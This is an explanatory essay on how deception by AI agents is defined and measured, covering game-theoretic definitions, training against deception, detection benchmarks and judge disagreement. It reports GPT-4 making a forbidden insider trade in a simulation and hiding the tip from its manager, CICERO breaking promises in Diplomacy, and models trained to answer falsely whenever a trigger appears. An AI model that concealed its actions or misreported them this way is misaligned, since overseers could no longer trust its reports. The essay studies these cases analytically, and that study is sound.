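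Sharkey and Sharkey would go further and keep robots for young children or vulnerable older people off the market until manufacturers provided convincing evidence of benefit, as drug makers must. They doubt that a robot could solve the problem by repeatedly telling people it is only a machine, since people may become attached to it anyway. A developer who relies on such reminders would need to test whether they change what users believe and do.

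## A weak defender who acts strong

A test of what users end up believing does not require anyone to know what the machine or its maker intended. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023), a paper on defining deception for artificial agents, instead keeps the traditional requirement of intention. It defines both intention and belief by how an agent would behave in other circumstances, so that one can look for them in a computer program. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain this definition with a small war game and use it to train agents that do not deceive.

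### Why the weak defend

A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The defender knows its own type, but the attacker doesn't. The defender chooses to defend or retreat, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type. These are the defender's payoffs:

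| Defender | If the attacker attacks | If the attacker holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the attacker attacks only defenders who retreat. A strong defender defends and gets 3. A weak one gets 2 by defending and would get only 1 by retreating, so it defends too. Because both types defend, the attacker learns nothing from seeing a defender defend, and the probability that the defender is strong stays at 90%. The attacker gets 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking, so it holds back. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

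The defender earns 2.9 on average. If it were honest, defending when strong and retreating when weak, it would earn 2.8, and the attacker would never make a mistake.

### Testing for belief and intention

Ward's definition uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the war game, one arrow runs from the defender's type to the defender's decision, and another from there to the attacker's decision. Arrows also run to the defender's payoff from its type and both decisions, and to the attacker's payoff from the defender's type and the attacker's own decision. No arrow runs directly from the defender's type to the attacker's decision, so the attacker can learn about the type only from what the defender does. One can use the graph to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of the game and left the rest alone.

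On this account, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. Suppose the defender is weak, but the attacker holds back, as it would if it saw that the defender was strong. If it saw that the defender was weak, it would attack. The attacker therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) adopt this definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* and add that if an agent would act the same way in both cases, its behaviour does not reveal what it believes.

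The test doesn't measure how confident the agent is. Suppose that attacking a weak defender were worth 10 instead of 1, and that every defender still defended. Attacking would then be worth 1 on average and holding back 0.9, so the attacker would attack. Under the test, the attacker would believe that the defender was weak, even though it assigned a 90% probability to the defender being strong. "Belief" here means acting on an assumption, which is why Starace and colleagues also call it acceptance.

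The test for intention concerns the agent's reasons. In Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative, and $U$ the agent's payoff. The agent intends outcome $o$ if

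$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat{\pi}}[U_o]$$

Here $U_o$ is the payoff when $o$ is certain to happen anyway. A further condition keeps irrelevant outcomes out of $o$: no smaller part of it may be enough to satisfy the inequality. In the war game, $o$ is the attacker's holding back, and the defender's average payoffs are:

| Defender's policy | Attacker free to respond | Attacker certain to hold back |
|---|---|---|
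| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The defender earns 2.9 by always defending, but would earn 3.0 by being honest if no attack could follow. When weak, it defends to prevent an attack, so it intends the attacker not to attack. The further condition limits this intention to cases where the defender is weak, because a strong defender would not be attacked under either policy.

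Under this test, foreseen side effects do not count as intended. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not set the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still set it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he foresees both. Some legal notions of intent, by contrast, include side effects that are almost certain.

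### Three conditions

Ward's definition combines the two tests. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if:

1. the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision;
2. the receiver believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the sender does not believe the proposition.

The weak defender meets all three conditions. It would defend whether it was weak or strong, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own type, although it can see what its type is. It therefore does not believe that it is strong, which is all the third condition requires. (Sahbane and colleagues write that the defender does not believe it is weak. This is also true by the test, but the definition calls for "strong".) If the third condition required the sender to believe that the proposition was false, as the traditional definition does, the defender would not meet it.

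Philosophers have a separate reason for the weaker condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he seems to have deceived her, even though he never believed it was dangerous.

The first condition also departs from the traditional definition, because the sender must intend the receiver's decision but need not intend the false belief. In the war game, the weak defender does not even create the false belief, since 90% of defenders are strong and an attacker who saw nothing would also hold back. Defending keeps the attacker from finding out the truth. Several philosophers count this as deception because they hold that one can deceive people by causing them to go on believing something false. The signal is not misleading relative to the prior, because it leaves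 the attacker's probability that the defender is strong at 90%. It is still deceptive by Sobel's test, because retreating would have revealed that the defender was weak.

An honest mistake is not deception under these conditions. A weak defender might follow the honest policy but have faulty instruments that show it is strong. It defends, the attacker holds back, and the defender gains. But the defender acts as though it were strong and would have retreated if it had learned it was weak, so it shares the attacker's belief that it is strong, and the third condition fails.

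The firefly that imitates another species' mating signal meets the second condition, since the approaching male acts as though he had found a mate. The first condition excludes her if she flashes by an inherited rule whenever a suitable male passes. She would then keep flashing even if prey were certain to arrive without it, so luring him is not her reason for flashing in the required sense. If she stopped flashing once a meal was certain, the result could be different. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural test can attribute intention to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent.

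### Training agents not to deceive

In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to compare two ways of preventing deception during training. The first, path-specific objectives, removes an arrow from the causal graph. In the war game, they removed the arrow that runs from the defender's decision to the attacker's, so the defender learned as if its actions could not affect the attacker. That left only the reward for acting according to its type, and the defender learned to retreat when weak.

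The second method is shielding, in which a program checks each new policy before the agent may adopt it. The program tests the three conditions in every possible state of the game and rejects the policy if all three hold in any one state. The defender again learned the honest policy.

The methods gave different results in a second game, where the sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report to a receiver who has to guess it. The sender gains when the guess is right, but in one round in ten it gains more if the receiver picks the next number up (or 0, if the number was 2). Without any safeguard, the sender learned to misreport in those rounds. The receiver still did best to trust the reports, since nine in ten were true. With shielding, the sender learned to report truthfully every time. With the arrow removed, it learned nothing, because it can only earn something in this game by influencing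 the receiver, and a safeguard that prevents all influence also prevents teaching and honest advice.

The demonstrations used games that anyone can solve by hand. The receiver's strategy was fixed, each game lasted one round, and the shield needed a safe policy to start from. Someone also had to specify in advance which proposition to check, so the shield could not detect deception about any other.

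### Asking what an agent would do otherwise

Ward and colleagues tried the intention test on systems too complicated for such exhaustive checks. One was a program trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, so by the test it intended to get the coin.

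They also tested the language model GPT-4 by telling it to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. The test gives the natural answer that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed once the outcome was certain, the test absurdly implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the danger in the request more obvious. With a language model, one can guarantee an outcome only by changing the prompt, which can affect the answer for other reasons.

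*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also infers intention from behaviour, taking consistent gaps between a language model's scores on paired questions of similar difficulty as evidence of deceptive intention. Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found that behaviour that looks deceptive can arise without the mechanism researchers had proposed to explain it. Belief is no easier to establish because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, a change of context readily alters what a model appears to believe.

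### Two meanings of "functional"

Starace and colleagues use Ward's definition to decide which projects fall under a proposed safety scheme for research on deceptive AI. The scheme has four levels, modelled on those for work with dangerous microbes. One advantage of the definition for them is that it does not require lying. A game character that two of them had built misled other programs mostly through true statements and framing. Misdirection of this kind made up 95.8% of its deception, so a fact-checker would have missed nearly all of it.

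They call the definition "functional" because it depends on observable behaviour and makes no claim about mental states, yet its first condition is intention. Most other authors use "functional" for definitions that leave intention out, as the survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does. It defines a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits or could benefit the sender, if that action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and if that belief conflicts with the sender's own. The belief does not have to be false.

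The two approaches are closer in practice than this suggests. To separate deception from a language model's accidental errors, some of which happen to please users, Chen and colleagues look for false signals that become more likely as they become more useful to the sender, recur reliably in similar contexts, and demonstrably change what the receiver does. The first sign resembles Ward's test, since both concern whether behaviour depends on what it achieves. But a firefly's flash can meet the survey's standard because natural selection preserved it for its effect, whereas Ward's definition requires the firefly herself to adapt.

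### Is intention necessary, and is it enough?

The traditional argument for requiring intention is that it separates deception from honest mistakes. The distinction affects who deserves blame, and Ward and colleagues list responsibility and blame among the concepts that rest on intention. Knowing whether an agent intends to deceive should also help predict what it will do. An agent that defended in order to prevent attacks would have a reason to try something else if defending stopped working, whereas a moss-coloured grasshopper keeps its colour even on bare rock, where it is no longer camouflaged.

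Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, accepts that deception requires intention but argues that intentionally causing a false belief is not enough. A drug company makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to think they are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange pills. A homeowner scents a house with pine, and buyers overestimate its value. Cohen holds that both manipulate people without deceiving them, because neither a colour nor a smell makes a claim that could be untrue.

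For Cohen, deception gives a person's judgment false information, while manipulation interferes with the judgment itself. The false information need not be in words. In Kant's example, someone packs a suitcase in plain view so that others will expect a journey. Cohen counts this as deception because packing conventionally means that someone is about to leave. A true statement can manipulate people through its wording. For example, one shop advertises a 3% surcharge for credit cards, and its neighbour describes the same difference as a discount for cash. Customers wrongly conclude that the neighbour is cheaper, though both signs are accurate.

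Ward's definition would count the pills and the pine scent as deception. The company intends people to buy, they buy because of a false assumption about the pills' strength, and the company does not share that assumption. Cohen thinks this blurs the moral distinction between deception and manipulation. Deceiving someone is wrong unless something justifies it, but much manipulation, such as smiling to put people at ease or waiting for a good moment to ask a favour, needs no justification. We have a duty not to tell others falsehoods, but at most a weaker duty to make sure they reason well about what we show them.

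The moral difference is plausible for smiles but less so for the house, where the seller profits from an error they intended to cause. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, a reply to Cohen, argues that such cases are even more common than Cohen suggests and defines deception in terms of evidence. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* concludes that the two categories partly overlap, so a moral judgment about one does not automatically apply to the other. The choice of definition matters greatly for a rule about sales programs, because a program that arranged true statements so that customers misjudged the price could comply with a ban on deception in Cohen's sense but violate one in Ward's.

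Animals are the main difficulty for definitions of deception that require intention. Artiga and Paternotte complain that accounts designed for humans tend to be too intellectual to apply to other organisms. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the biological approach to people too, and holds that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends that. This challenges the reply that "deception" simply means something different in biology.

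If so, the need to exclude accidents is not a reason to require intention, because function excludes them just as well. This doesn't affect the arguments from blame and prediction. For software, there is also a practical difference between function and intention. Finding a behaviour's function means studying how it arose, as with the robots that evolved misleading lights, while an evaluator can test for intention by rerunning the finished program under changed conditions.

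### Three definitions, one game

The belief-manipulation definition does not count the weak defender's move as deception, because the attacker makes no mistaken inference. The attacker correctly believes there is a 90% chance that the defender is strong, and is unlucky the one time in ten that the defender is weak, like the poker player facing a bluff at equilibrium. Even a mistaken attacker might not be a victim. If it thought that half of all weak defenders retreat, it would put the chance of a strong defender at about 95%, but it would still hold back, so the defender would gain nothing from the error.

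The error matters when strong defenders are rarer. If only 40% are strong and every weak defender defends, the attacker should attack. But an attacker who thinks that only a quarter of weak defenders defend will see a defense, infer a 73% chance that the defender is strong, and hold back. A defender who relies on this mistake deceives by Ettinger and Jehiel's standard.

Under the false-communication definition, whether a weak defender deceives by defending depends on what defending means. When everyone defends, defending carries no information. But when the defender is strong, both players do best if the attacker holds back, so under Skyrms and Barrett's method of looking to shared interests, defending means "I am strong". A weak defender's signal is then false, and it benefits the defender, who gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 from retreating.

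| A weak defender defends, and the attacker holds back | Belief-manipulation definition | False-communication definition | Ward's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% are strong, and the attacker knows that all defend | Not deception | Deception, if defending means "I am strong" | Deception |
| 40% are strong, and the defender relies on the attacker's mistake about how many weak ones defend | Deception | Deception | Deception |
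| Faulty instruments tell an otherwise honest defender that it is strong | Not deception | Deception, if such signals tend to pay | Not deception |

To judge a defender by Ward's definition, an evaluator would rerun the game with an attacker that cannot attack, make sure the defender has learned this, and see whether it now retreats when weak. A program with the fixed rule "always defend" would not change, so the test would find no intention in it, even though in the original game it behaves exactly like a defender that would change. Starace and colleagues deal with this by looking for intention in the program's design, asking whether it was built that way because of its effect on the target.

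## A language model that conceals an insider trade

Starace and colleagues can look for intention in the design of a program built to mislead. Nobody designed the language model GPT-4 to hide insider trading, but it did so in a simulation that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn describe in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). Researchers still disagree about what the simulation showed.

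GPT-4 continues the text it is given, and here the text cast it as an automated trader at an investment firm, under pressure to make money. It received a tip about a coming merger, but company policy forbade it to use the tip. In the runs the paper is known for, GPT-4 bought the shares anyway and left the tip out of its report to the manager, though no one had instructed it to lie. Shkolnikov, who rebuilt the simulation for a 2026 critique, points out that the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often GPT-4 made the trade.

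### One transcript, several definitions

A transcript of such a run contains the tip, the trade and the report, so a reader can easily establish that the report is misleading. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting deception from a model's internal activity, calls a falsehood "contextual" when the transcript alone is enough to show that it is false. A flat denial of the tip is a contextual falsehood. A report that credits market analysis and never mentions the tip may contain no false sentence, but by Sobel's test it deceives a manager who would have learned the truth from full disclosure.

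It is harder to identify how GPT-4 benefited from the concealment. The trader in the story keeps its profit, but GPT-4 owned no shares. Under Bond and Robinson's definition, the benefit could lie in training, if this kind of concealment was rewarded there, much as natural selection preserved the firefly's flash. A transcript contains no evidence of whether it was rewarded.

The belief-manipulation definition requires a manager who draws a wrong conclusion, but the manager in the simulation was only a character in the prompt. The case could fit well with a real manager. Suppose she has read months of accurate reports on ordinary trades and assumes that the report on a trade made after a secret tip is just as accurate. She would be making the same mistake as the coarse receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment. To meet the definition, the model would also have to choose its report in order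 to exploit that mistake.

Several definitions written for AI depend less on the deceiver's state of mind. Park, Goldstein and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals, as long as its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs in others and this pattern makes sense as a means of winning a game, pleasing a user or reaching some other outcome.

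Their clearest example is CICERO, a program that Meta trained to play the board game *Diplomacy* and to be largely honest. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England against anyone who did so, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. Because CICERO made the agreement with Germany first, it can't have promised England sincerely and then changed its mind. The trading transcript has no such earlier message to another party.

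Park and colleagues consider the objection that a language model only plays roles. They reply that a system can learn to adopt deceptive roles, and that this is dangerous whatever one calls it. Their reply is sound if the purpose is to reduce harm, but it doesn't explain why the model produced the false report.

Chen and colleagues, in the 2025 survey with the same main title, add the receiver's action and the sender's gain. Their definition also covers a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth over time, such as a misleading report followed by a denial. Its weakest part is the condition that the receiver's belief must conflict with the sender's own. The definition is meant to avoid claims about a model's mind, but an evaluator applying this condition still has to say what the model believes.

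The survey also objects that game-theoretic accounts of deception presume full rationality. The objection applies to some of them, but Ettinger and Jehiel dropped that assumption for this reason.

### A machine that flips coins

Shkolnikov imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it.

| First coin | Second coin | Resulting report | Chance |
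|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Admit | True | 1/4 |
| Trade | Don't admit | False, and hides the trade | 1/4 |
| Don't trade | Admit | False, and confesses to nothing | 1/4 |
| Don't trade | Don't admit | True | 1/4 |

An evaluator who labels transcripts would call this machine deceitful a quarter of the time, even though nothing in it selects the false report for its effect on anyone. If the coins are biased so that the machine trades nine times in ten and denies trading nine times in ten, 81% of its transcripts look deceitful, but it still doesn't select the false report for its effect.

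Checking whether the machine denies more often after it has traded doesn't reveal whether coin flips decide its answers, because a careful human insider denies every time, guilty or not. Strong and weak defenders behaved alike for the same reason. The difference appears when denial stops being useful. An insider has little reason to lie to a manager who has already seen the tip, whereas a machine that answers by coin flip would deny as often as before.

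The example is a weaker objection to the functional definitions than it first seems. Chen and colleagues require false signals to become more likely as they become more useful, and the coins fail that test. Park and colleagues look for behaviour that promotes an outcome, and the coins promote none. The example is a strong objection to inferring deception from a single transcript. It is also a problem for Bond and Robinson's definition, taken literally. With the biased coins, 81 of every 82 false reports hide a real trade, so false reports do tend to benefit the machine. To exclude them, one has to add, as Fallis and Lewis do, that the benefit must explain why the signal occurs.

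### Four mistaken attributions

Shkolnikov lists four ways to read too much into a model's output and tests each on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Anyone can download and run these models, so an experimenter can read the probability they assign to each answer before the software picks one.

**Deferred commitment** means taking a later answer as evidence of an earlier decision. Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model's state was too, and no run could contain its own choice. When later asked what they had chosen, the models still gave answers, which were spread over the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability. The models can therefore keep a secret choice stated in the prompt,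 but they will also report a choice when none was made.

Some methods question a model afterwards to find out what it believed. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model "itself considers false", and compares the model's answer to a hard question with its later answer to an easier one. Shkolnikov objects that the second answer shows only what the model favours after reading the second question. In the trading case, the transcript shows that the model had the tip, but this doesn't establish whether its later account of why it traded is accurate.

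**Selection misattribution** concerns how software turns a model's probabilities into words. Software often picks the next word partly at random, as it did in the 2023 simulation, so a transcript can contain an answer to which the model gave a lower probability than the true one. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The software's settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false. If that rate holds for each model, chance produced a false answer about 5% of the time for Gemma and 1% for Qwen. Chance at these rates can make a single transcript misleading, but it is too rare to explain why a model conceals in most runs.

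**Utility misattribution** means assuming that a model favours a falsehood because of what the falsehood achieves. For this test Shkolnikov returned to the trading story, and measured the preference for concealment as

$$q = \frac{P(\text{concealing answer})}{P(\text{concealing answer}) + P(\text{truthful answer})}$$

**Emergence misattribution** means crediting the model with a strategy that came from its prompt or its training. Here Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave only a goal and a reason to conceal with one that also spelled out the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to $q$.

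| Change to the story | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The manager doesn't already know about the tip | 33 | 13 |
| The same, positively worded questions only | 59 | 25 |
| The same, negatively worded questions only | 8 | 1 |
| The trader's stated goal is profit, and concealment keeps the gains* | 12 | 9 |
| The trader's stated goal is profit, and concealment forfeits the gains* | 3 | 4 |
| The prompt supplies the tactic as well as the goal | 48 | 24 |

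\* Positively worded questions only.

The first row is the most interesting because concealment did not affect the money in that comparison. Both models still leaned further towards concealment when the manager could be misled, and the coin machine would never do this. But the effect nearly disappears for Qwen when the question is "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?", where answering yes conceals the truth.

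The sentence saying that the manager knows about the tip also repeats that the trader received it before the announcement, and that reminder could make the truthful answer more likely whatever the manager believes. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up with different descriptions of the manager's knowledge. The first run failed the checks on whether the models had registered those descriptions, and the revised version left unclear whether the manager's beliefs explain the effect.

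The profit rows are odd because a trader who cares about profit should conceal less when concealment costs money, yet the profit goal still raised concealment slightly. Perhaps the models had learned that greedy traders in stories hide things. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably track which answer would cost money.

A model that has just read an instruction to hide the tip, as in the last row, will naturally hide it more. The gap remained when the models reasoned before answering, at about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen when Shkolnikov cut off the reasoning before it revealed the answer. This shows that giving a model a goal and a motive is not equivalent to giving it a ready-made tactic. It doesn't show that the models cannot work out the tactic themselves, nor does Shkolnikov claim that it does.

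The fourth mistake also differs in kind from the others. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit requires an intent to mislead in order to achieve an objective, but someone else can supply that objective. A model that hides a trade because its prompt gave it a profit goal could therefore be deceitful, even without proof that the goal is the model's own.

### Error, habit or strategy

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, use one false sentence to show how little the words themselves reveal. A model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. It may have no accurate information and produce something plausible. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The definitions divide these cases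 differently:

| Why the model makes the false claim | Shi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | False-communication definition | Belief-manipulation definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the facts | Behavioural deception, if systematic | Error | Not deception, unless such errors tend to pay | Not deception |
| Training rewarded agreement | Behavioural deception | Deception, if the pattern is reliable and useful to the system | Deception, if approval counts as a benefit | Not deception |
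| The false belief serves the model's objective | Strategic deception | Deception | Deception, if such claims tend to pay | Deception, if the user's trust is a mistake that the model exploits |

Shi and colleagues say that they follow Park and colleagues, but their definition covers any output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs. It drops the clause about pursuing another outcome, so it includes ordinary hallucination, which Park and colleagues had set aside. The broad definition suits a survey of everything that misleads users but is less useful for someone who has to fix the problem, because the first case requires better information and the third requires a change in what the system pursues.

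For strategic deception, Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that the model has an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and chooses its output on that basis. They list the trading simulation among the documented examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind are less sure. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they point out that the prompt in effect instructs the model to play a trading bot with an elaborate persona. The model may treat the manager as a character and the person who wrote the prompt as its audience, in which case it does not intend to deceive any real person.

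They collected some evidence that models notice such fictions. When they asked several models whether the scenarios in a widely used honesty test looked like prompts from real use, the larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. But a model that recognizes a fiction when asked may not have treated it as fiction before the question.

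A second problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But in the honesty test, Gemini almost always went back to its own name when asked to stop role-playing. So when Gemini falsely claims to be Qwen, it may be making an honest mistake caused by the prompt, even though the claim contradicts what it says elsewhere.

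Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety and mates, and work out from its behaviour what it believes. A language model's beliefs and goals are both in doubt, and many combinations of the two would explain the same sentence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest that agents which act as well as talk may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their words. In the trading simulation, the model's statements can be checked against the recorded trade.

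An evaluator could ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate each answer twice, once for how likely it was to be correct and once for how firmly they could defend it. When Qwen3-32B was told to give a false answer, its correctness rating in one set of scenarios fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its defensibility rating fell less. Low correctness ratings also helped identify deceptive answers that nobody had requested, scoring up to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

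The method worked less well on models trained to answer falsely whenever a trigger appeared. Some of them rated their false answers as probably correct. The training had changed either what they believed or what they reported, and we cannot tell which from the ratings. Asad and colleagues caution that such ratings do not directly establish an internal belief.

### Measuring the listener

The listener's beliefs are easier to measure. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares five measures of deception on the same conversations. Language models played both sides of four tasks: persuading someone to view a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over a set of objects. Twenty people then rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness.

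The measure that Abdulhai and colleagues propose, belief misalignment, compares the listener's errors before and after the conversation. If $\phi$ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs at the start and the end, and the speaker makes $n$ statements, then

$$R = \frac{\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1}{n}$$

The double bars add up the errors over all the facts. If a listener starts with two facts wrong and has four wrong after eight statements, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. The score is negative if the listener ends with fewer facts wrong. The table shows how each measure compared with the human ratings, along with its average for two of the tasks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

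| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings | Charity | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of statements that a judge model thinks intend to deceive | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Deception rating | How deceptive the judge model finds them | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Falsehood count | Share that the judge model finds deliberately false | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move, in any direction | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
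| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth they end up | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Bargaining looks more deceptive than the charity appeals on the first four measures, but less deceptive on the last. Fund-raisers can mislead through emphasis and omission, which a count of false statements misses.

Belief misalignment correlated most closely with human judgement, but its lead is small for a sample of 60 conversations. The 95% confidence interval around its correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the runner-up's correlation. The rescaling also makes the averages hard to interpret. If 0 is the largest possible improvement in the listener's beliefs and 1 is the largest possible deterioration, then 0.5 means no change, and the bargainers on average left their listeners better informed.

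The listener in these conversations was another language model, and its beliefs are estimates too. In one charity conversation, the worker truthfully described a planned kitchen in Kenya in the first reply, yet the final estimate was that the donor disbelieved in the kitchen. The measure may therefore count some of the listener's confusion as deception. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that a listener who misreads the speaker would inflate the score, but say that their rational listener avoids the problem.

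The baseline matters more for the insider trade. Suppose the manager is 90% sure, before any report, that the trade rested on ordinary research, and a denial raises this to 95%. Her error has grown by only 0.05, so belief misalignment is slight. If the model had told her about the tip, her error would have fallen to zero, so the denial left her 0.95 further from the truth than an honest report would have. A measure that starts from the listener's prior will miss most concealment, because concealment usually works by leaving in place an assumption the listener already holds.

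Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a penalty in training. On the house task, the misalignment score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard model of the same size. The task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, which is a larger drop than their description of the result suggests.

### One definition, different judges

Newer work has started to show how much a deception score depends on the judge. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) had different judges apply the same definition to the same transcripts. The definition was roughly that the system makes an important claim that goes beyond, or against, what its evidence supports. Each of three language models judged 120 conversations with each of the three, including itself. The figures are the percentages of conversations in which the judge found no violation.

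| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first under one judge and last under another. Even when two judges give nearly the same total, they may be flagging different things. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differed by only two points on GPT-5.5's conversations, but they both flagged only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. Opus 4.7 more often flagged small concessions to a user who kept pushing, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal errors of fact. The judges were given the same definition but in practice applied different ones.

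The pass rate also depends on the standard of evidence. About 80% of GPT-5.5's conversations passed when Fogliato and colleagues told the GPT-5.5 judge to flag anything plausible, and more than 90% passed when they told it to flag only unambiguous cases.

*WOLF* (2025) has language models play the party game Werewolf and collects two labels for every statement. The speaker reports whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players report whether they think it was and how suspicious they are. This separates the speaker's account from the listeners' judgments, but a model that has just lied to the other players may not label its own statement honestly.

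Other recent tests try to avoid counting errors as deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) looks for statements to the user that contradict the record of the agent's actions. By this standard, an agent deceives if it reports importing ten files when the record supports only eight, but not if it passes on a corrupted tool result and had no reason to notice the corruption. The insider trader's denial would count, and so would silence about the tip if the rest of the report left a false impression. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, acknowledges that definitions requiring intent could classify some cases differently.

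*DecepEval* (2026) gives each model a neutral version of every task and an induced version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. Across 1,532 instances and nine models, these additions increased deception, even in models that rarely deceived without them. Ignorance of the facts should affect both versions about equally, so the increase suggests something other than error. It could still come from role-play, because a model can infer from the added pressure what kind of story it is in.

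### What an evaluator can claim

The 2023 transcripts do not establish deception under the belief-manipulation definition, because they contain no real manager who made a mistake and no evidence that the model chose its report to exploit one. Under the false-communication definition, a denial of the tip is false, but whether it is deceptive depends on who the communicator is and whether they benefit. If the communicator is the trader in the story, it gains. If it is GPT-4, somebody would have to show that concealment was rewarded in training. If it is a firm that uses such a model to trade, the firm may gain until a regulator finds out. Park and colleagues' definition is the easiest to satisfy. It requires that concealment recur across runs, mislead whoever relies on the reports, and serve some end other than accuracy.

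An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can report how often it made misleading statements, as long as the report specifies who judged the statements and by what standard of evidence. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a firm doesn't need a theory of the model's intentions to decide that an agent that misreports its trades should not be trading.

To claim that the reports misled anyone, the evaluator has to measure what a listener believes. In the trading case, the evaluator would give some managers the model's report and others a full account of the same trade, then ask both groups where the idea for the trade came from. The difference between their answers measures the effect of the concealment. If the evaluator also knows how often such reports are false, they can work out what a manager should have concluded, and so whether the manager made the mistake that Ettinger and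 Jehiel require.

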